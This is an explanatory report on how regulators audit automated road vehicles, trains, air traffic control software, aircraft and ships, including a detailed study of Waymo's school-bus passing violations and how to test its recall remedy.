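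So a large fleet should be audited after a set amount of exposure, and a small one at fixed calendar intervals. Nobody could carry out a full audit every five weeks, but the frequent check can be narrow. The auditor would compare the crash list with police reports, confirm the mileage and rerun the sequential test for that software version. That test can detect a doubling in about two weeks if its crash records are complete, and the five-week check would show whether they are. The full audit, with interviews and track tests, could remain yearly.

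Changes to a system need their own audit rule. The FAA's understanding of MCAS became outdated when Boeing gave the system more power over the stabiliser, and a fixed audit schedule would not have revealed that. A robotaxi operator should have to tell the auditor about changes to what the software can do, the conditions it drives in, the sensors and the remote assistants' workload.

If only major updates trigger an extra audit, an operator could avoid the audit by splitting a major update into many minor ones. Ten updates that each shorten a car's following distance by 2% would together shorten it by 18%. So the auditor should compare each new version with the last version that passed an audit, as well as with the version it replaced.

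### Triggers for an extra audit

The operator and the authority should agree in advance on what triggers an extra audit, so that they don't have to argue about whether one is needed while a problem gets worse.

| Trigger | When it applies | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Major update | New perception or planning software, or a large accumulated change since the last audited version | Replays, and random footage from the new version |
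| New city or weather condition | Before launch, and again after a set number of encounters | Local rules, maps and situations missing from the old record |
| Indicator breach | A safety performance indicator stays over its limit after the operator has responded | The claim behind the indicator, and why the response failed |
| Cluster of complaints | More complaints in one place than chance would easily explain | The complaints, and the logs for the same times and streets |

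Each trigger needs a threshold high enough to avoid frequent false alarms. Suppose a company operates in 15 cities and receives an average of four complaints a week in each. By chance alone, a city will receive ten or more in about 0.8% of weeks, so a threshold of ten would cause about six false alarms a year across the 15 cities. A threshold of 12 would cause fewer than one. The first response can also be quick, since an auditor who reads the complaints may find in an hour that they all came from one widely shared video.

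Operators can object that audits after updates would discourage them from releasing improvements. This is a serious concern if a correction could prevent injuries. An urgent correction should go out immediately, and the audit should follow once the new version has driven far enough to produce evidence. An expansion into snow or a new city can wait for the audit, because the delay doesn't leave a known danger on the road.

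US regulators recently used another kind of trigger when Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service. The service began in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of the vehicles, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA wants to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some federal standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

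Opening the query on the first day of service makes any problem with the certification easier to correct, because the fleet is still small. But the query covers only certification. A favourable result would support Tesla's view that the car meets federal vehicle standards, and would reveal almost nothing about how well it yields to pedestrians. Tesla plans to expand gradually to more vehicles and places, and each new city would be a suitable trigger for an audit of how the cars drive.

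## How do audits differ for trains, air traffic control, aircraft and ships?

Almost all the automation that auditors examine on railways, in aviation and at sea follows rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning appears mainly in trials, as the last column of the table shows.

| Mode | What automation decides in ordinary service | What is on trial | Where machine learning comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
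| Rail | When driverless metros start, brake and close their doors | Driverless passenger trains on open main lines | Spotting people and objects on the track |
| Air traffic control | Nothing that replaces a controller's decision, though tools predict conflicts | Software that directs simulated aircraft | Some of the simulated controllers |
| Aircraft | How to hold course, height and speed, and how to land in fog | Taxiing, take-off and landing guided by cameras | Recognising runways in images |
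| Ships | How to hold a course or planned track | Avoiding collisions, docking and sailing without a crew | Recognising other vessels in images |

### Trains

A driverless metro such as Line 14 in Paris runs on closed track, often behind platform doors, so its software rarely has to recognise a person. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains across remote Western Australia since 2018. Ordinary passenger lines are harder to automate because people, animals and fallen trees can reach the track. In Hamburg, four suburban trains began to drive themselves on one section in 2021, but a driver stayed in the cab to watch the line. To replace that driver, software must also watch the line, so trials on open lines combine rule-based driving with learned models that interpret camera and lidar data.

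The best-known warning sign of railway accidents is a signal passed at danger, when a train runs past a red signal without permission. It is more clearly linked to harm than most near misses on roads. British signals usually have about 180 metres of clear track beyond them, called the overlap. A train that stops 20 metres past the signal is still within the overlap, but one that runs on for 250 metres may have reached another train's path. EU statistics separately count the cases in which the train reached such a danger point.

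On an automated line, the number of trains that pass a stop signal is a much less useful indicator. Protection software calculates the train's stopping distance and applies the brakes before the signal, so the count should be close to zero whether or not the railway is safe in other ways. An auditor learns more from counts of trapped passengers, trains that overshoot the platform, people on the track, and trips that staff drove by hand with the protection switched off.

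EU railway law also contains numerical targets. Each country has reference values for deaths and serious injuries per train-kilometre, with ten serious injuries counting as one death. For technical equipment, a failure that could directly cause a catastrophic accident should happen at most once in a billion operating hours. Showing this from experience would take 3 billion hours without a failure, by the rule for event-free records, or about 4,100 years for a fleet of 100 trains running 20 hours a day.

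Engineers check the software's logic and calculate how often its hardware will fail. This works when the software follows rules they can read. A learned obstacle detector can fail because an image differs from its training data, which component failure rates don't predict. Auditors have to test it on a large random sample of encounters, as they would a robotaxi's perception software.

A signalling system can fail even when its rules are readable. In October 2017, a signalling computer on the Cambrian line in Wales restarted and stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a screen in the control centre had wrongly shown the limits as loaded. An audit that relied on the screen would have missed the fault, but comparing the list of limits with the messages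 that trains received would have exposed it.

Auditors can often use existing records to compare a train's movements with its permitted limits. Trains with the European Train Control System carry a juridical recorder, whose data can serve as legal evidence. It stores the train's speed and position, the brake commands, the driver's actions and the limit of the train's permission to move. An auditor can use these data to tell whether a train went too far or too fast, without interpreting a scene. The recorder was not designed to show whether a camera missed a person on the track, so trains that use machine learning to perceive their surroundings need image records as well.

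EU law divides railway auditing between two "common safety methods", which are procedures that every member state has to use. Under Regulation 1078/2012, train companies, track managers and maintenance organisations monitor their own safety management systems. They choose priorities, collect data, correct shortcomings and check whether the corrections worked. Under Regulation 2018/761, national safety authorities supervise these organisations through interviews, document reviews and inspections, concentrating on the largest risks. A separate national body investigates serious accidents. None of this covers metros, which have the most experience with driverless trains, because the EU's railway directives exclude them and leave them to national law.

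### Air traffic control

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. The closest is ARGOS, a prototype that uses hand-written methods rather than machine learning and comes from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. National authorities therefore still audit human controllers and their tools. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority oversees NATS, the main air traffic control company.

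Audits of air traffic control focus on losses of separation. In cruising flight, this typically means that two aircraft were less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically at the same time. International standards require providers to keep radar and radio recordings for at least 30 days, so an auditor can recalculate the distances and hear the instructions given to pilots.

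Collisions are far too rare to count, so authorities set a target level of safety and calculate whether the airspace meets it. For collisions caused by a loss of vertical separation, the usual target is 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. When authorities reduced the vertical gap at high altitude from 2,000 to 1,000 feet, they allotted half of this to aircraft that fail to hold their height accurately. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

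2.5 × 0.058 × (1.7 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The first is the number of oncoming aircraft that each aircraft passes per hour at the next flight level. The second is the probability that the two aircraft are aligned sideways, and the third is the probability that height errors eliminate the 1,000 feet between them. A rate of 2.5 per billion hours is too low to observe, but monitoring stations can measure the height errors of thousands of aircraft, and analysts can use those measurements to estimate the third number.

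This half of the target excludes mistaken instructions. If an AI controller cleared two aircraft to the same height, the error would count against the other half, together with human mistakes. An auditor would have to estimate how often such errors happen from the software's actual instructions, but there is no operational record of these yet.

The best available evidence comes from Project Bluebird, a collaboration between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Carvell and colleagues adapted NATS's first course for trainees, which lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in an imaginary sector called Medway. The software could practise on the training exercises but not on the exam. Instructors watched the three half-hour exam runs, and a certified assessor then judged them. As with human trainees, an unsatisfactory result in any one area meant failing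 the exam.

The trials covered two programs, neither of which had learned from data. Hawk applies rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm that repeatedly adjusts flight paths in search of better ones.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
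| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk failed on safety in August even though it kept every pair of aircraft far enough apart. The assessor found one unsafe instruction and six occasions when Hawk had not ensured separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. For example, when one aircraft has to climb through another's level, the controller can turn the second aircraft away first instead of relying on a forecast that they will miss each other by 6 miles.

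Judging technique is a better test than counting losses of separation would have been, because three half-hour runs without a loss are compatible with a true rate of up to two an hour. The assessor could find a weakness in those 90 minutes that the count didn't reveal. An assessor could likewise fault a robotaxi for passing a parked van too fast, even if no child steps out.

The exam relies on the expert judgement of instructors, at least seven of whom independently marked each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and some by software. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above chance, and they were as consistent about the software as about the trainees. This supports using the exam for machines, although a second assessor would still help with borderline candidates.

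The result is weaker evidence of readiness for real traffic. The trial left out radio communication and human factors, and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. Carvell and colleagues also appear to have used the same three exercises in both rounds. Hawk's developers had read the assessor's comments on the first round, so part of the improvement could be specific to those exercises. The test is also only the first simulator exam for trainees, who must complete several more stages of training before getting a licence.

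No machine-learning agent has yet been put through the test in any published result. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that the project has built five mature agents, some of which use reinforcement learning, where software improves by trial and error. The 2025 trials included only the agents based on rules or optimisation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another agent, which its developers plan to put through the same assessment, with an added check on whether instructors can follow its reasoning.

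### Aircraft

Autopilots have long held an aircraft's course and height, and many airliners can land themselves in fog. This software follows fixed rules, and under certification guidance in Europe and the United States, a catastrophic failure should be no more likely than once in a billion flight hours. Fixed rules don't guarantee safety. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS followed fixed rules and contributed to two fatal crashes. Software trained on data is at an earlier stage. By 2020, an Airbus test airliner had used image recognition to taxi, take off and land by itself, with pilots on board.

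Airlines review ordinary flights as well as accidents, through flight-data monitoring. After each flight, the airline copies the recorded data, and software flags the flight if it went outside set limits, for example by flying 25 knots too fast at 1,000 feet above the runway on approach. An analyst removes false alarms. A trusted colleague, often from the pilots' union, may ask the crew what happened without passing their names to managers. The airline then looks for patterns, such as many fast approaches to one runway. EU rules require flight-data monitoring for airliners above 27 tonnes, whereas US airlines take part voluntarily in FAA-approved programmes.

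Like in-service monitoring on the road, flight-data monitoring finds only events that somebody has defined. It also records what the aircraft did in more detail than why it did so. If a learned model chose the approach path, the airline would need to store the model's version, inputs and confidence alongside speed and height.

National authorities audit airlines, but their rules for learned software are still mostly proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes four levels of AI in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Level 0 AI processes information without a link to decisions, and level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI decides or acts while a person oversees it. Level 3 AI works with little or no real-time human intervention.

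In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each branch of aviation. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June covers level 3 and reinforcement learning for the first time, and its consultation closed on 12 August. An auditor cannot fail an airline for departing from a draft, but can already use the questions in EASA's conference paper, including how an operator would detect a decline in performance or a change in incoming data, and what access an authority needs for its checks.

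EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. That is sensible as long as the verification happens. If a planner approves 400 AI-generated schedules in an hour, or one every nine seconds, an auditor should treat the tool's output as unverified. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. An auditor can examine one version of a learned system and know that the same version is flying, but an audit of a learning system starts to go out of date immediately. The roadmap is a plan and doesn't bind airlines or manufacturers.

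### Ships

Autopilots that hold a planned track are common at sea, but crewless cargo ships are rare. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* began commercial voyages in 2022 with a crew on board while its owners prepared it for autonomous operation. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) sees the industry turning from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is an executive at ABS, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them.

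In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (the MASS Code). The code is voluntary and has applied to cargo ships since 1 July (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even from ashore. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032.

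An "experience-building phase" comes before then, and the framework for it is on the agenda of the IMO safety committee's December 2026 session. The U.S. Coast Guard expects countries to submit data on how the code works, which the IMO will use to find where the code needs changing. This is a chance to agree on units of exposure before ships generate the data. If one country reports incidents per voyage and another reports them per hour under autonomous control, nobody will be able to combine the figures.

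Auditors usually measure a close encounter at sea by the closest point of approach, the smallest distance between two ships if both hold their course and speed. Suppose two ships approach head-on from 6 nautical miles apart, each at 12 knots, on tracks half a mile apart. Their closest point of approach is half a mile, which they will reach in 15 minutes. That often gives a remote operator time to assess the situation and intervene, which a robotaxi's remote assistant doesn't have when a pedestrian steps into the road. The rules for preventing collisions at sea also call for good seamanship, which is about as hard to quantify as careful driving.

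Large ships carry a voyage data recorder. ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2016) lists its inputs, which include bridge audio, radio calls, the radar and chart displays, and alarms. Much of the evidence about decisions comes from the bridge microphones, which record officers discussing what they see. On an empty bridge the microphones record nothing useful, so the recorder has to log the software's choices instead.

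A draft of the MASS Code would have required records of an autonomous navigation system's movements and activities to the same level as a voyage data recorder. *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), an IMO paper whose sponsors included Spain and the United Arab Emirates, proposed deleting that passage because the sponsors believed other clauses on data logging covered it. An auditor should rely on the adopted text for the recording requirement. An industry code from Maritime UK (2023) adds a record of which control centre is in charge and of every handover, which matters for any remotely supported vehicle.

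Safety-management audits in shipping follow the International Safety Management (ISM) Code. The company's certificate must be checked every year, and each ship's certificate at least once between five-yearly renewals. The country whose flag the ship flies is responsible for the audits but often delegates them to a classification society that the shipowner pays, which creates a conflict of interest. IMO's *MASS Code* has a chapter on managing safe operations, which covers both the ships and the remote centres, and another on software, with headings such as explainability and controllability.

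In May the IMO also approved guidance on remote ISM audits, listed in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026). An auditor can reasonably examine a control centre's logs and staff rosters remotely. Salt on a camera lens is harder to see over a video link, and a crewless ship has nobody aboard to clean it off or report it.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act contains two duties that resemble parts of a performance audit. A high-risk system has to log events automatically, and its provider generally has to keep those logs for at least six months. The provider also has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life (post-market monitoring). Neither duty applies directly to most AI in vehicles.

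The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the Act in July and postponed its high-risk rules. The table shows the position since then.

| System | Do the two duties apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI that controls traffic lights | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components of cable cars and recreational boats | Yes, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |
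| AI safety components of road vehicles, main-line trains, aircraft, air traffic control equipment and marine equipment | No, sectoral law governs them | None under the Act |
| AI safety components of machinery, such as port cranes | No, but machinery law must adopt equivalent duties | 2 August 2028 |

The Act covers traffic lights because it treats road traffic management as critical infrastructure. Road traffic is the only mode of transport named in *Recital 55*. In its examples, the European Commission counts software that adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not a platform that only analyses traffic flow. The Act also covers cable cars and recreational boats, because its first annex lists the safety laws for those products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a component can qualify either because its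 purpose is to reduce a danger or because its failure would create one.

The annex's second list includes the laws on cars, main-line railways, aviation and marine equipment. For products on that list, the AI Act mostly requires the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new sectoral rules. Those requirements include logging but not post-market monitoring, which is in another chapter. Under a change made in July, new rules for machinery must also reflect the articles on monitoring and incident reporting. Future rules for trains or aircraft could therefore include the Act's logging without its monitoring, unless the sector's own law provides for monitoring, as the EU's rules for automated vehicles already do.

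ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) gives vehicle safety components as an example of what the August 2028 date covers, but the regulation itself leaves them to vehicle law. ERTICO is a partnership of transport companies and authorities, so its members may plan around that date.

A system already on the market when the Act's rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that buys AI traffic lights in 2027 may therefore have no logging duty under the Act for three years, so it would be wise to require logging in the contract.

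The Act may not cover rule-based automation, because its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. Much metro software probably works this way. A learned obstacle detector added to a metro would count as AI, but the railway law on the second list excludes metros, and road traffic is the only form of transport in the Act's critical infrastructure category. Unless another product law applied, national rules would have to set all the audit requirements.

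### What road audits could borrow

Aviation's confidential reporting system would be easy to copy. Since 1976, NASA has collected safety reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics on behalf of the FAA. NASA removes the names before the FAA sees the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the person responsible reports it within ten days. At Cruise, a similar channel run by an outside body would have given any employee who knew that a car had dragged a pedestrian a way to report it. Auditors can't use voluntary reports to calculate how often a fault occurs, but they can learn of faults that no indicator covers.

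Aviation also audits normal flights. In a line operations safety audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit, note the problems that arise and how the crew deals with them, and promise not to identify anyone. Robotaxi auditors could observe remote assistants in the same way. In an hour on an ordinary night shift, they might find that an assistant answers two cars at once or confirms plans before the picture has fully loaded, habits that would not appear in a list of incidents.

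Independent investigators are a third candidate. In aviation they are separate from the regulator, so they can criticise its decisions. International rules also require them to investigate serious incidents, such as near-collisions, even when nobody is hurt. US investigators already examine robotaxi crashes. If they had also examined repeated events without injury, their work would have covered Waymo's entries into closed lanes.

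Authorities need auditing too. The IMO audits its member states, and in May its safety committee passed the lessons from 11 of these audits to a specialist sub-committee. The UN's aviation agency runs a similar programme. A comparable scheme for road authorities could test whether they have the staff and data to supervise a large fleet.

Other features of these regimes depend on conditions that roads lack. An aviation authority can assign inspectors to each airline because there are few airlines. This could also work for robotaxi companies, which are few, but not for millions of privately owned automated cars serviced at thousands of garages. Pilots and controllers train on their equipment and know how to report its faults, whereas pedestrians have had no training in how a robotaxi behaves, and nobody can require them to have it.

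Audits of trains and aircraft rely on controlled space, which is the hardest feature to transfer to road vehicles. An airliner has an assigned height and a train has a stretch of track to itself, so an auditor can define a violation as a distance. For example, two airliners at the same height may already be too close at 4.9 nautical miles apart. On the road, no single distance separates safe passing from dangerous passing, because a car that passes a cyclist at 1.5 metres may be driving well at 30 km/h and dangerously at 90 km/h.

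## What should follow when an audit finds a fault?

Grading a fault as "major" doesn't change how a fleet drives. At the failure rate estimated for version 8.3, the invented robotaxis would still make about 60 fast cyclists brake or swerve every three months. If the authority gives the operator six weeks to correct the fault, it accepts that about 28 more cyclists will have to brake or swerve. It could instead ban the turns until the correction is ready, which would protect the cyclists but make some trips longer.

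### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan with a deadline | Few people are likely to get hurt before the deadline | The corrected system passes a test written into the plan |
| Closer monitoring | The evidence is inconclusive, or a correction has just gone out | A set number of encounters without a breach |
| Narrower operational design domain (ODD) | The fault appears in conditions that the operator can avoid | The remedy passes a test in those conditions |
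| Recall remedy | Every vehicle with the same software or part has a safety defect | Every vehicle has the remedy, and the remedy works |
| Suspension | Serious harm is likely and no narrower limit would prevent it, or the authority can't trust the operator's evidence | The operator proves the correction and restarts in stages |
| Withdrawal of approval | The operator can't or won't correct the fault | A new application |

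An authority can combine these responses. The choice depends largely on whether the operator can recognise the dangerous conditions in advance. The invented cars can't know how fast the next cyclist will ride, but they can take routes that avoid right turns across cycle lanes. Waymo narrowed its ODD in a similar way after an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026. Transport Topics reported that, while Waymo worked on a final remedy for the 3,791 vehicles it was recalling, it limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur.

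Closer monitoring is a poor response to a fault that the auditor has already confirmed. It doesn't protect anyone by itself, because it only helps people notice the next failure sooner.

### Who holds the powers

| Place | Who can act | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | NHTSA | Demand information, order a recall, seek fines or a court injunction |
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Restrict, suspend or revoke permits to test or deploy |
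| California | Public Utilities Commission | Suspend or revoke permits for paid rides, and impose fines |
| EU | The national authority that approved the vehicle | Require corrections, withdraw the safety management certificate or the approval |
| EU | Market surveillance authorities in each country, and the European Commission | Restrict sales or order recalls; the Commission can also fine manufacturers |
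| Great Britain | The government and its regulators | Issue compliance and redress notices, impose fines, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation or operator's licence |

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA has no approval it can withdraw. Companies usually start recalls themselves, knowing that the agency could order one. NHTSA can also compel them to answer questions. It warned Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that failing to answer promptly and fully could lead to penalties of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

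California's permits allow a more precise response. When the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, the rest of the service could continue. The state has also closed a gap in ordinary traffic enforcement. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The notice carries no fine of its own, so its effect depends on whether the DMV looks for patterns. Several notices about the same mistake may be more worrying than a larger number about different ones.

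In the EU, withdrawing a type approval mainly affects vehicles that the manufacturer has not yet sold or registered. To take an operating fleet off the road, a country may have to order a recall or use its own traffic and taxi laws.

The British powers come from the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the government can use them when a company breaks its obligations, or when a vehicle can no longer drive itself safely and legally or commits a traffic infraction. A redress notice can require a company to make up for harm or inconvenience it has caused. The Act covers every response in the first table except the recall, which existing vehicle law provides. The scheme has not been tested in practice because its safety principles are still in draft.

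### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along the bus's left side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles.

Waymo's engineers found a cause that month. The cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature began to cause trouble with a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what others would do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software could now classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, causing the car to drive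 on.

On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to correct the fault outside the normal release schedule. The company installed the new software between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, after looking at evidence that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. When Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, every affected car already had the new software, and the company knew of no collisions.

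The school district in Austin, Texas, had been using cameras on its buses to count illegal passes by Waymo's cars. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers on 20 November, listed 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but it could only send tickets and couldn't order the cars off the road. Four days after the letter, an NHTSA official, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it had met the demand. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

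Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because some cars didn't receive the updates until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. Community Impact (2025) reported a 20th citation on 1 December, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

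The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for an oncoming school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. The account is preliminary, and the board can recommend changes but not order them.

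The recall remedy could hardly have prevented this violation. It addressed cases where the software drove on to avoid blocking a bus, but here the software requested help and a person gave the wrong answer. Other violations may also have had different causes. Waymo's recall report linked 12 citations to the defect, but Austin alone had issued 20 by then, so at least eight either had a different cause or had escaped Waymo's analysis. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director said that some cars had not stopped at all. Before accepting a remedy, an auditor should ask for the cause of each known failure and check which failures the remedy covers.

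NHTSA closed its evaluation in November 2026 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, nearly three-quarters of the company's fleet according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy date, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is confidential in the opening document, dated 6 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

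Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Its reply and NHTSA's statement can both be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the remedy, and almost a year has passed since. If there had been 20 incidents in 8 school weeks before the remedy and 30 in the 35 after it, most would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. Any incident after the remedy still shows that the problem had not gone away.

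The absence of citations since March is good evidence of a later improvement, provided Austin's cameras kept running and Waymo's cars kept meeting its buses. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November, and at the old pace Waymo's cars would have committed around 30 violations in Austin. But the improvement came months after Waymo had called the problem fixed, and the lack of citations doesn't show which change worked.

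### Testing the remedy

A remedy needs its own test, with a pass mark set before the operator installs it. Suppose an invented fleet illegally passes the bus in 1 of every 500 encounters with a stopped school bus. After a correction, how many encounters without a failure would show that the rate has fallen? By the rule for event-free records, the 95% upper limit after *n* clean encounters is 3/*n*. Setting this equal to the old rate gives

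3/*n* = 1/500, so *n* = 1,500.

If the rate were still 1 in 500, the cars would get through 1,500 encounters without a failure only about 5% of the time. With one failure, the operator needs about 2,370 encounters to conclude with the same confidence that the rate has fallen, and with two, about 3,150.

The auditor has to set the number of allowed failures beforehand. If the operator could restart the count after each failure, a fleet that had not improved would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

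Passing the test shows only that the cars are better than they were. An authority that wants fewer than 1 failure in 5,000 encounters needs a test of 15,000 encounters without a failure. Cars that have improved can also fail the test. If the correction halved the failure rate, the cars would complete 1,500 encounters without a failure only 22% of the time. An operator whose remedy fails should therefore have the option of a longer test, planned in advance, while any restriction stays in place.

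Large fleets can reach these numbers quickly. Waymo's safety chief said its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). But the test that Austin hosted in early December 2025 was far too small to verify a remedy, though Waymo described the work as data collection. Two cars and seven buses spent four hours in a parking lot. Even if each car had met a bus every two minutes, that would have been 240 encounters, and a perfect result would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 80. The district recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

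The operator should gather evidence in stages, so that not all of it comes from driverless cars operating around children. It can first replay recorded encounters through the new software, then repeat them on a closed site with dummies, then drive the routes with a person ready to brake, and finally record encounters in ordinary service. The sample should also include difficult cases. If all 1,500 encounters involved a car following a bus, they would provide little evidence about how a car behaves when it arrives from a side street, as in Atlanta, and none about whether remote assistants answer correctly.

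This test should measure violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, rather than per mile. Suppose the invented fleet drives 10 million miles during the school year, meets 5,000 stopped buses and passes 10 of them illegally. Over the summer it drives another 10 million miles and meets none. Its violations per mile for the whole period are half the school-year rate, although the cars are no better, while the rate per encounter is still 1 in 500. NHTSA focused on encounters in its December 2025 request, which asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. An auditor could count the encounters independently by matching the cars' location logs against the buses' own tracking and stop-arm records.

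Comparing the fleet with one motorist causes a similar error, because a fleet meets many more buses than any single driver and would collect repeat tickets even if it were more careful. Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of Austin's school police, told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, and told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning." He was right that tickets don't correct robotaxis the way they correct people. A ticket may change a motorist's behaviour the next morning, but it changes a robotaxi's only if an engineer acts on it.

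Waymo told the station that it had seen "material improvement" since the software update. The public count was not enough to confirm or refute this. There were five known violations between 17 November and 12 January, a period of about five school weeks after allowing for holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, seven or eight would be expected, but five or fewer would still occur by chance about 24% of the time. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objected in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that improvement is easy when performance starts out so poor. An operator that claims improvement should publish the number of encounters and failures before and after the change.

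A good result also applies only to the software version that was tested. The feature that caused the school bus fault had been in Waymo's cars without causing it until an update to a different part of the software triggered the problem. Regression tests guard against this by checking that a new version still handles everything the old one did. The operator keeps every past failure as a test scenario, along with variations in speed, angle and lighting, and runs them all before each release. It can also replay the 1,500 clean encounters on a computer, which is much faster than collecting them again, and then check a new sample on the road.

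The tests also have to check for side effects. A car that never moves to let a priority vehicle through will not pass a school bus, but it may block an ambulance.

Federal recall reporting does not provide this kind of check. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminded Waymo that it must file eight quarterly reports after a recall, followed by three annual ones. These reports mainly show how many vehicles have received the remedy. A robotaxi company can reach 100% within days, whether or not the remedy works.

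### Restricting the cars while engineers work

Waymo handled its construction-zone fault more cautiously than its school-bus fault, when its cars kept running near school buses while engineers prepared the November update. In May 2026, the company restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area, and it was still developing a remedy in mid-June. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* noted that diverted trips could take longer. Diversion may also increase the risk of injury, because surface streets usually have more injury crashes per mile than freeways. But keeping a car off the freeway prevents it from entering a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software.

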